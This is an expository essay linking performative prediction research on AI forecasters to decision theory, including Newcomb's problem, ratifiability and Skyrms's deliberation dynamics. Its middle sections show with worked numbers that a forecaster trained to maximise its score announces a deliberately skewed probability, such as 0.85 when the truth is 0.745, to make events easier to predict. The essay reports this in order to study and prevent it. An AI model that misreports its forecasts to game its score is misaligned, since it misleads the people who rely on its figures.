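# Self-consistent forecasts, ratifiable choices and equilibria of deliberation

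## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and two theories of choice

A self-consistent forecast is a probability that matches how often the event happens, even after people have heard the forecast and acted on it. Most forecasts, such as those of eclipses, do not affect what they predict, but a prediction about a share price can move the price, and a warning about a bank can cause a run on it. Computer scientists study such cases because the usual methods of training a forecasting system assume that its forecasts have no effect on the outcome. Since the 1960s, philosophers have worked on the related problem of how to choose when one's choice is evidence about the circumstances in which one makes it. Some of the answers in the two literatures coincide, which helps to explain what a trained forecaster will announce.

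### The newspaper and the bank

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. Write p for the forecast, meaning the probability that the forecaster announces, and f(p) for the probability that the run really has once p is in print. The function f is the influence function. For an eclipse its graph is a flat line. For the bank, Oesterheld and colleagues chose

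f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2,

which rises with p everywhere except for a tiny dip below p = 0.01, so that a more alarming figure nearly always makes a run more likely. The formula is an invention for the sake of the example, and nobody fitted it to the behaviour of real depositors. Some of its values, to three decimals, are these:

| Announced probability p | Real probability f(p) |
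|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

If the newspaper prints 0.3, enough depositors stay calm that the real probability is a little under a quarter, so the forecast was too high. If it prints 0.8, the forecast was slightly too low. At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 the subtracted product is zero, so f(p) equals p and the forecast is exactly right. These three are the self-consistent forecasts, or fixed points of f.

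Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty in a forecaster because a reader who knows that the announced figure matches the real probability can base a decision on it. If the gap between p and f(p) could be of any size, the reader would learn nothing from the figure. They acknowledge that the standard has limits. The newspaper is equally honest whether it prints 0.1 or 0.9, but if it prints 0.9, the bank will probably face a run.

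The influence function can account for everything else that affects the event if we average over it. Suppose that after some announcement p, the chance of a run is 0.2 if the central bank steps in and 0.6 if it does not, and the forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely. Then f(p) is 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly treat f(p) as the belief a well-informed forecaster would hold about the event, given that it has announced p. Where they discuss training, they treat it as the probability that the event actually occurs. The two are equal if the forecaster estimates its own influence correctly.

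### Paying a forecaster to be accurate

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Some natural rules give forecasters an incentive to misstate the probability. Suppose a forecaster who announces probability p receives p points if the event happens and 1 − p points if it does not. When the event has probability 0.7, the expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This increases with p, so the forecaster does best by announcing certainty.

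The quadratic score repairs this by penalising the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, counting the event as 1 and its absence as 0. If the event has probability q, the expected score of announcing p is

S(p, q) = −[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²].

Higher is better, and the best conceivable score is zero. Hold q at 0.7 and try some announcements:

- p = 0.5 gives −(0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25) = −0.25
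- p = 0.6 gives −(0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36) = −0.22
- p = 0.7 gives −(0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = −0.21
- p = 0.8 gives −(0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64) = −0.22
- p = 1 gives −(0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) = −0.30

The best announcement is 0.7, and in general it is q. Expanding the formula and collecting terms gives S(p, q) = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero when p = q and negative otherwise, so announcing q scores higher than any other announcement.

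A rule with this property is strictly proper. For any fixed q, only announcing q maximises the expected score, so S(q, q) > S(p, q) whenever p differs from q. The quadratic score is one of many strictly proper rules. Another is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Developers use it, with the sign reversed, as a training loss for large language models.

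The proof holds q fixed while p varies. This is the usual assumption in the theory of scoring rules, and it is harmless for an eclipse but false for the bank. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.3 and the forecaster then works out that the real probability is 0.246. At that probability, a forecast of 0.246 would have scored better. But if the newspaper had printed 0.246, fewer depositors would have worried, and the real probability would have been about 0.195. Strict propriety determines the best forecast for a given probability, but not what a forecaster should announce when each forecast changes the probability.

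### Gradients and stop-gradients

A modern forecasting system contains many adjustable numbers, and training changes them to raise the score. The gradient is a list of how fast the score would rise if each number were increased slightly. A gradient update moves each number a small distance in the direction that raises the score, and training repeats this step many times.

The simplest forecaster has one adjustable number, the forecast p. With q fixed, the slope of the quadratic score in p is 2(q − p). At p = 0.5 and q = 0.7 the slope is 0.4, and a step of one tenth of the slope moves the forecast to 0.54.

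When the outcome depends on the forecast, the score is S(p, f(p)), and changing p affects it in two ways. It changes how close the forecast is to the real probability, and it changes the real probability itself. The second change affects the score because some probabilities are easier to score well on than others. Even a perfectly accurate forecaster expects −0.25 on an event with probability 0.5, but −0.09 on one with probability 0.9. An ordinary gradient of S(p, f(p)) combines the two effects.

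A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training program to use the current value of f(p) but treat it as a constant when calculating the slope. At p = 0.3 the bank has f(p) = 0.246, so the slope is 2(0.246 − 0.3), or −0.108, and the update lowers the forecast slightly. The slope leaves out the depositors' reaction to the lower forecast. That reaction enters only in the next round, when the computer evaluates f at the new forecast and again treats the result as a constant. The forecasts therefore influence the probabilities used in training, but no update's slope includes that influence.

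Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no function leaves its input unchanged and also has slope zero everywhere, so the stop-gradient is a notational convention rather than a true function. The convention is borrowed from commands in machine learning libraries.

A forecaster can also come to behave as though it had a stop-gradient even if nobody programmed one. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe a system that learns from historical data. Its forecasts during training can't alter past events, so it would gain nothing from a method for steering events. Such a system may acquire a good model of the world and learn to match its forecasts to that model, without ever learning to pick forecasts for their effects. Treutlein and Hudson present this only as a possible outcome of training. What such a system does once its forecasts start to affect events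 depends on what it has learned.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its main tool is expected value. To find the expected value of an option, the agent multiplies the value of its result in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds up the products. The probabilities need some care, as a familiar piece of bad reasoning shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass her exam, and also wasted effort if she is going to fail, so she should not study.

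Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives numbers for the example. Passing is worth 1 to the student if she has studied and 5 if she has not; failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. Not studying is therefore better whether she passes or fails. But she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. The expected value of studying is 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. She went wrong by applying the principle of dominance, that one should take an act which does better in every state, to a case where her act changes the probabilities of the states.

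So an expected value needs the probability of each state *if the agent performs the act*. The meaning of that phrase is clear enough in everyday cases, but the physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which two reasonable interpretations give different probabilities. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

The agent faces a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. On the table stand a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. If the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it has already put a million dollars inside. If it predicted that the agent would take both, it has left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all of this. The payoffs in dollars are:

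| | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should judge an act by how good one expects things to be, given that one does it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment calculates the expected values for an agent who is 99 per cent confident in the prediction. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. On these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value if the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05 per cent, which is only slightly better than chance.

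Causal decision theory is the view that one should judge an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever it cannot affect. The being filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose. Let m be the agent's probability that the million is already inside. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000m, and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever m is, so on this view the agent should take both boxes.

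### One formula, two probabilities

Both theories tell the agent to maximise expected value, and one formula serves for both. Kment writes it as a sum over outcomes; as a sum over states S it is

U(A) = Σ Pr_A(S) × V(A, S),

where V(A, S) is the value of doing A when the world is in state S, and Pr_A(S) is the probability of S if the agent does A. The theories part ways only over Pr_A(S).

In evidential decision theory, Pr_A(S) is the conditional probability P(S | A), the share of A's probability that falls in cases where S holds. In causal decision theory, it is the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A. If the act cannot influence the state, such as the contents of a box filled yesterday, the causal probability is P(S) for every act. If the act influences the state and nothing else links the two, the evidential and causal probabilities are equal, which is why the student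 should study under both theories.

The causal version goes back to a 1972 letter from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, which proposed using the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would hold" to calculate an act's expected utility. In the letter, published as Stalnaker (1980), he grants that an agent should bet against getting the million after taking both boxes, and bet on it after taking only one. He sees no reason for regret in this, because acting differently would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Later versions avoid conditionals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Brian Skyrms and Lewis each listed the possible states of whatever the agent can't control, weighted each state by its unconditional probability, and considered the act's effects within it. In Newcomb's problem their formulas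 and Stalnaker's give the same answer.

Philosophers have argued over that answer for more than fifty years without agreeing. Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, so the agent can follow that advice without hearing it. One-boxers reply that people who take one box mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, used their taunt as the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Schwarz reports the standard answer, which is that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but nobody gets rich by changing seats. On this view, the one-boxers were offered better options and chose the slightly worse one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, causal decision theorists can still concede that anyone expecting to meet the predictor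 would do well to develop a disposition to take one box beforehand.

The dispute also arises without a being with uncanny powers. Suppose smoking were harmless and a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's version, smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that one smokes and 0.2 given that one does not. Under evidential decision theory, the expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so the theory recommends abstaining, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, which looks right to most people in this case.

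Kment describes a bet, due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which causal decision theory looks wrong. An agent who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything must either raise an arm or keep it down. The bet is on whether yesterday's state of the universe made keeping it down inevitable. If it did, raising the arm pays ten dollars and keeping it down pays one. If it did not, raising the arm loses one dollar and keeping it down loses ten. Raising the arm is nine dollars better in either case, and the agent cannot change the past, so causal decision theory recommends raising it. Yet an agent who raises the arm is certain to lose a dollar, and one who keeps it down is certain to win one. Kment concludes that neither theory is right in every case, and that the agent should weigh the two according to how likely it is that facts beyond the agent's influence already determine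 the act.

The newspaper's forecaster faces a choice of the same general form. Its act is to announce p, the states are a run and no run, and the value is the score. A stop-gradient makes training compare possible announcements against a single probability of a run, much as a causal decision theorist compares taking one box and taking two against a single probability that the million is there. But the forecast affects what depositors do, whereas the agent's choice cannot affect the money in the box. A causal decision theorist who knew how depositors respond to the forecast would count their reaction among the effects of the announcement. Which of the two theories does a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient resemble, and what does that imply about its forecasts?

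## Training that ignores a forecast's influence, and training that exploits it

Knowing exactly which forecasts training favours helps us tell which theory of choice a trained forecaster resembles. Which forecasts it favours depends on whether the training lets the forecaster gain from its forecast's effect on the event.

If the trainer wants the highest score, the best announcement is the score-maximising forecast, the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). Here p affects the score both directly and by changing the probability f(p) against which it is scored. If the trainer instead wants a forecast that needs no correction after publication, the forecast must be performatively stable, meaning that it scores best against the probability it produces. Such a forecast p* maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p, where f(p*) is held fixed as p varies.

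Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced both ideas for machine learning in general. They study any predictive model whose use changes the data it is later applied to. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, and performatively stable if retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues apply the two ideas to a single announced distribution, with scores in place of losses.

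### The two gradients

With a stop-gradient and the quadratic score, the slope that drives training is, as in the bank example,

2(f(p) − p).

This slope always points from the forecast toward the real probability, and it is zero only where the two are equal.

Without the stop-gradient, the slope must also include the change in q. The quadratic score multiplies out to 2pq − q − p², so with p fixed its slope in q is 2p − 1. When the forecast moves by a small amount, the real probability moves by f′(p) times that amount, where f′(p) is the slope of the influence function. The full slope is therefore

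2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p).

The factor 2p − 1 is the difference between the score if the event happens, −(1 − p)², and the score if it does not, −p². A forecaster that announces 0.7 will score −0.09 or −0.49, so it is 0.4 better off if the event happens. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compare the forecaster to a trader who has bought many securities that each pay a dollar if some candidate wins an election. The trader will buy a few more at a loss if the purchase itself makes a win more likely. In the same way, the forecaster will accept a small error if the error raises the probability of the outcome it has forecast as more likely.

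The extra term is thus a reward for making the event more predictable. The form of the score from the previous section, −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), shows this. The first part penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes unpredictability, which is largest when q is one half. At a self-consistent forecast the inaccuracy is zero, and a small departure d from it adds a penalty proportional only to d². The same departure changes the unpredictability by an amount proportional to d, which is much larger when d is small. So unless the forecast is exactly one half or the influence function is flat at that point, some small departure from honesty raises the score.

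### An example in numbers

Let f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, so that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the real probability by three. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.7, since 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.7. The full slope of the score is 2(0.49 − 0.7p) + 0.3(2p − 1) = 0.68 − 0.8p, so the score is highest at p = 0.85, where the slope is zero.

| Announced p | Real probability f(p) | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Score |
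|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.020 | 0.230 | −0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| 0.8 | 0.730 | 0.005 | 0.197 | −0.202 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | −0.201 |
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.182 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.166 | −0.210 |

The score-maximising forecaster announces 0.85 for an event whose probability is then 0.745. This misleads its readers by more than ten percentage points and raises its expected score by only 0.009 over the honest forecast of 0.7. Announcing certainty would score exactly the same as announcing 0.7. With a stop-gradient, training that started at 0.85 would compute a slope of 2(0.745 − 0.85) = −0.21 and lower the forecast.

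This is a special case of an example that Perdomo and colleagues use to distinguish stability from optimality. A coin's bias depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on a number θ that the model has learned. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the influence. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). Setting μ = 0.14 and ε = 0.3 gives 0.2 and 0.35, so the forecasts for X = 1 are 0.7 and 0.85. The two values agree only when ε is zero.

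If a forecast tends to defeat itself, as an epidemic warning may when people take precautions, the distortion is in the opposite direction. For example, if f(p) = 0.91 − 0.3p, the self-consistent forecast is again 0.7, but the score-maximising forecast is about 0.66, which gives the event a probability of 0.71. The forecaster plays down the danger, people relax, and the event becomes slightly easier to predict.

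### Stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent. Treutlein and Hudson give a short proof, as do Oesterheld and colleagues.

If p* is self-consistent, then f(p*) = p*, so S(p, f(p*)) = S(p, p*). Because S is strictly proper, announcing p* scores higher than announcing anything else, so p* is stable. Conversely, if p* is stable, then it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over p. Since f(p*) is fixed here, strict propriety implies that the only best announcement is f(p*) itself, so p* = f(p*).

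The proof holds for any f, even a discontinuous one. It does require the scoring rule to be strictly proper, because under a rule that gave every announcement the same score, every forecast would be stable. The proof does not establish whether a self-consistent forecast exists or whether small-step training would find it.

The proof works for every strictly proper rule, so they all have the same stable forecasts, but their score-maximising forecasts differ. With f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, a forecaster that maximises the logarithmic score announces about 0.795, which makes the real probability about 0.728. Another rule is the quadratic score plus a bonus of one point whenever the event happens. For a fixed probability, the bonus has the same expected value whatever the forecaster announces, so the rule is still strictly proper and the stop-gradient slope is still 2(f(p) − p). But the bonus adds f′(p)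 to the full slope, which becomes 0.98 − 0.8p. This is positive all the way up to p = 1, so the score-maximising forecaster announces 1. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gives this rule as an example of one that rewards making a chosen outcome more likely, whether or not that makes the world more predictable.

### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson describe the difference between the two objectives as a difference in when two players move. In their "oracle game", one player picks a forecast p, the other picks a probability q, and the first receives S(p, q). The second player does best by matching q to f(p), and in their version loses half the squared difference between the two. They suggest thinking of the players as two parts of one system, one that decides what to announce and one that keeps the system's beliefs up to date.

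A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the running example, p = 0.85 with q = 0.745 is not an equilibrium, because with q fixed at 0.745, the forecasting player would do better with p = 0.745. The other player would then do better with q = 0.7135, and the adjustments would continue down toward p = q = 0.7, the only equilibrium. An equilibrium requires p = q for the forecasting player and q = f(p) for the other, so p = f(p). The equilibria are therefore the self-consistent forecasts, which are also the stable ones.

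If the forecasting player instead moves first and commits to p, it can work out that the other player will then choose q = f(p). It therefore maximises S(p, f(p)), which gives p = 0.85 and a score of −0.201 rather than −0.210. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Perdomo and colleagues found the same structure where a bank publishes its rule for granting loans and applicants then adjust their records to suit it. The bank's best rule, given that applicants will adjust, is the performatively optimal one.

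Much of the work on performative prediction treats the performative optimum as the goal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal in the loss a decision-maker actually suffers, and develops algorithms that minimise that loss directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

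Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the stable forecast. The disagreement is over whether the score matters in itself or only as a way to get accurate forecasts. A lender loses real money on bad loans, so it has reason to reduce that loss by any legitimate means, including by changing how borrowers behave. A newspaper scores its forecaster only to get accurate figures, so a forecaster that scores higher by announcing 0.85 when the truth is 0.745 defeats the purpose.

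### How common the distortion is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast the score-maximising one for every influence function. Given any such rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an influence function f whose only self-consistent forecast is p*, but for which some other forecast scores higher.

The construction uses G(p) = S(p, p), the score of an accurate forecast of p. For every strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex (its graph curves upward), as −p(1 − p) is for the quadratic score. Such a curve has no highest point in the interior, so some other probability p′ has a higher G than p*. Oesterheld and colleagues choose an influence function that leaves almost every forecast nearly correct but pulls the event's probability slightly toward p*. For example, f(p) = 0.9p + 0.07 has its only self-consistent forecast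 at 0.7, with a quadratic score of −0.21. Announcing 0.9 produces a real probability of 0.88 and a score of about −0.106. The forecaster misstates the probability by 0.02 but makes the event much easier to predict.

Such cases are also typical. Suppose that the influence function is drawn at random from a family of smooth curves, and that the scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with probability one, no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 maximises the score. For the quadratic score, the term 2(f(p) − p) in the full slope vanishes at a self-consistent forecast, so the slope can be zero there only if (2p − 1)f′(p) is also zero. This requires either that p is exactly one half or that f is flat at p. The theorem assumes that the random values and slopes of f are spread out smoothly enough for such coincidences to have probability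 zero. It does not cover influence functions that are flat everywhere, as for an eclipse, or forecasts of 0 and 1.

### How large it can be

The size of the error follows from setting the full slope to zero. For the quadratic score this gives

p − f(p) = (p − ½)f′(p)

at any score-maximising forecast strictly between 0 and 1. In the running example the right-hand side is 0.35 × 0.3, or 0.105, the gap between 0.85 and 0.745. The distance from the self-consistent forecast is larger, because the real probability has moved too. Dividing by 1 − 0.3 gives 0.15, the gap between 0.85 and 0.7.

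Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes. They measure the forecast's influence by L, the Lipschitz constant of f, which is the most that the real probabilities can move per unit change in the forecast. Under the quadratic score, the inaccuracy is at most L times the distance between the announced forecast and the uniform forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. If L is below 1, the distance from the self-consistent forecast is at most that bound divided by 1 − L. Perdomo and colleagues have a similar bound for models, and they can tighten it by adding a penalty on large parameter values to the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues reject that remedy for forecasts because a scoring rule with such a penalty is no longer proper and would encourage misreporting even about events that forecasts can't influence, such as eclipses.

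As L approaches 1, the bound on the distance from the self-consistent forecast becomes useless, and the distance can in fact be large. For example, an influence function could start at 0.024, rise with slope 0.97 to 0.8 at p = 0.8, and then stay flat. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8, with a quadratic score of −0.16. A forecaster that announces 0 instead scores −0.024. That forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but announcing it has made a likely event very unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues use a function of this shape to show that, for any strictly proper rule, the self-consistent forecast and the best-scoring one can be almost 1 apart.

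### Choosing the scoring rule to limit the error

No rule removes the error altogether, but if there are only two possible outcomes and L is known, a rule can make the error as small as desired. The gap p − f(p) at the best announcement equals f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p), where G′ is the slope of G and G″ is the rate at which that slope changes. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 30, the forecaster in the running example announces about 0.714, and the real probability is about 0.704.

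The drawback of this rule is its very uneven incentives. With K = 30, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score about 26 billion times as much when the real probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that a system trained on such a rule may be much worse at forecasting some probabilities than others, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. They also prove that any proper rule that guarantees a small error, exponential or not, must have stakes that vary enormously across the range, and that the ratio of the largest stakes to the smallest grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

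With three outcomes, even this remedy fails. Whatever the rule, some influence function with the given L makes every score-maximising forecast wrong by more than a certain amount, which is proportional to L when L is small. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle, so the forecaster can misreport in more than one direction. It can move along a curve on which accurate forecasts all earn the same score, where a small misreport lowers its expected score only slightly. If people react to that misreport by making the outcome more predictable, the forecaster scores higher than it would by forecasting accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues build such an influence function for any given rule. Their construction guarantees an error of only about 0.013L when L is small, so the theorem rules out perfect accuracy but leaves open how close a well-chosen rule could come to it.

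### Simulated errors

Oesterheld and colleagues also computed the worst inaccuracy under the ordinary quadratic rule for two outcomes, using straight-line influence functions with every slope from 0 to 1 and every position of the self-consistent forecast. Up to a slope of one half, the worst inaccuracy reaches its theoretical bound. At steeper slopes it shrinks, because f gets closer to the line on which every forecast is accurate and because no forecast can go beyond 0 or 1. The same experiment with the logarithmic score, reported in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, gave a worst inaccuracy of roughly one fifth of the slope, for slopes up to a half. At a slope of one quarter, that is about five percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the quadratic score.

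One simulation with five outcomes used 1,000 randomly generated influence functions, each a linear map from the five announced probabilities to the five real ones. The 52 runs that did not finish within two minutes were dropped, and the other 948 each yielded a score-maximising forecast and a self-consistent one. The score-maximising forecast's inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and real probabilities, averaged 0.100, which is about the error produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Its distance from the self-consistent forecast averaged 0.152. Both figures varied a good deal from run to run, and a quarter of the runs had an inaccuracy below 0.042.

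The strength of the influence predicted the error moderately, with a correlation of 0.31. The position of the self-consistent forecast predicted it somewhat better, at 0.41, and errors tended to be larger when that forecast was far from uniform. This fits the formula for two outcomes, in which the error grows with the distance from one half. Real forecasters may make errors this large more or less often, because the public need not respond to forecasts like a random linear map.

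### Scoring only the inaccuracy

To try to remove a forecast's influence, one can ask for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a large outbreak if the government orders social distancing and the probability if it does not. Once the policy is settled, the forecast may have no further effect on the outbreak. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that correct conditional forecasts then always exist, but that the usual proper scoring rules still fail to elicit them. Suppose the government picks whichever policy has the lower forecast, and the real probabilities are 0.5 with distancing and 0.9 without. An honest forecaster leads the government to order distancing and expects a quadratic score of −0.25. If it falsely announces 0.95 for distancing, the government does not order it, and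 the forecaster expects a better score of −0.09 for its correct forecast of 0.9.

One remedy that Boeken and colleagues propose is to score the forecaster only on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the real distribution. For a yes-or-no event, this means keeping the penalty (p − q)² and dropping the penalty for unpredictability. A forecaster that takes its influence fully into account then still does best with a self-consistent forecast, if one exists, because only a self-consistent forecast has zero penalty. An unbiased estimate of (p − q)² requires two independent outcomes under the same forecast. If each outcome is written as 1 or 0 and subtracted from p, the product of the two differences averages (p − q)². A lender with many similar borrowers could do this, but a newspaper that forecasts a run on one bank sees only one outcome.

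## Ratifiable choices and equilibria of deliberation

A performatively stable forecast still scores best once its own publication has set the probability. Decision theorists ask a similar question about any choice, namely whether an option still looks best to an agent who has become sure of choosing it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem still looks best to a causal decision theorist who is sure she will do so. In some other problems, causal decision theory leads an agent to a decision that looks wrong as soon as she has made it.

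### Choices that undermine themselves

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, illustrated the difficulty with an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and promises to come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks before. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. He knows all this and must decide where to spend the next day.

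Suppose the predictions are right nine times in ten, whichever city the man ends up in, and that survival is worth 1 to him and death 0. He cannot alter the book, so for a causal decision theorist the value of being in one city is the probability that the book names the other. If he thinks the book probably names Damascus, he should leave for Aleppo. But once he is sure he will go to Aleppo, he should be 90 per cent confident the book names Aleppo. Going is then worth 0.1 and staying 0.9. If he becomes sure of staying instead, the two values swap, so whichever city he settles on, the other looks better by 0.8.

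In Newcomb's problem, an agent who becomes sure of taking both boxes also gets bad news, because the million is probably missing. But taking both is worth 1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability of the million, so she has no reason to change her mind. The man in Damascus has no option that is better in every state, and whichever option he decides on, his decision is evidence that the other is better.

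In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases of this kind as counterexamples to causal decision theory. The best known is the Psychopath Button, and Arntzenius (2007) assigns numerical values to it in *No Regrets*. Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pushing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, but that the chance is 90 per cent if he pushes and zero if he does not.

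Pushing the button does not turn anyone into a psychopath, so a causal decision theorist uses the 1 per cent figure. Pushing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so Johnny decides to push. Once he is sure that he will push, he should think it 90 per cent likely that he is a psychopath, and pushing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. If he then decides not to push, he can be sure that he is not a psychopath, and pushing would be worth 10.

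In both cases, evidential decision theory gives an answer that does not change as the agent deliberates, because it evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on performing that act. Pushing is worth −89 and not pushing 0, so Johnny should not push the button. The man in Damascus has a one in ten chance of survival whichever city he chooses.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of evidential decision theory, added a test of stability to its second edition in 1983. He called an option ratifiable if it is the best one by the lights of an agent who is sure of choosing it. Write P(S | choose A) for the probability that the agent would give to state S on becoming sure of choosing A, and suppose that her act has no influence on S. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

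Σ P(S | choose A) × V(A, S) ≥ Σ P(S | choose A) × V(B, S),

where V(A, S) is, as before, the value of doing A in state S. Both sums use the same probabilities. The agent supposes that she has settled on A, asks what the world is probably like in that case, and then checks whether B would do better in such a world.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent reliable prediction, this gives the following expected values in dollars:

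| | Sure of choosing one box | Sure of choosing both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Take both boxes | 991,000 | 11,000 |

The test compares the figures within a column. An agent who is sure of taking one box would do better to take both, while an agent who is sure of taking both would lose by switching, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Ordinary evidential reasoning instead compares the 990,000 at the top left with the 11,000 at the bottom right.

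Jeffrey wanted a theory that recommends taking two boxes without appealing to causes. An evidential theorist needs a reason to compare figures within a column, and Jeffrey found one in the fact that a person can decide on one act and perform another. Someone who has decided to take one box might still slip and take both. If the predictor foresaw only the decision, the slip is no further evidence about the opaque box, and the million is still 99 per cent likely to be there. Taking both then has the higher evidential value as well.

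This argument depends on what the predictor foresaw. If she foresaw the act itself, including any slip, then someone who decides on one box but takes both will probably find the opaque box empty, so the evidential theorist has no reason to wish for a slip. For Arntzenius, the crux is whether the agent's probabilities for the outcomes, given each act, can change during deliberation. If they stay fixed, an evidential theorist will not regret taking one box.

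In 1982 Ellery Eells developed another attempt to reconcile the two theories, known as the "tickle" defence. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, an agent can notice that desire, the "tickle", before she decides. Once she knows she has it, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the gene, so an evidential theorist can choose to smoke. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) reports that critics judged both Jeffrey's attempt and the tickle defence to have failed.

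Ratifiability also gives no guidance in the unstable cases. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus, and neither pushing nor refraining is ratifiable for Johnny. If rational agents may choose only ratifiable options, neither of them has a permissible option.

### Skyrms's dynamics of deliberation

Brian Skyrms, one of the founders of causal decision theory, treated the wavering as a process that can come to rest. He began this work in 1982 and set it out at length in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). His agent has credences, meaning degrees of belief between 0 and 1, about her own acts as well as about the world. Her deliberation goes in rounds:

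1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her current credences about the state of the world.
2. She averages these utilities, weighting each act by her credence that she will perform it. The average is her status quo.
3. She raises her credence in acts that are better than the status quo, but only part of the way toward certainty.
4. Since her acts are evidence about the state of the world, she adjusts her credences about the state to match, and begins again.

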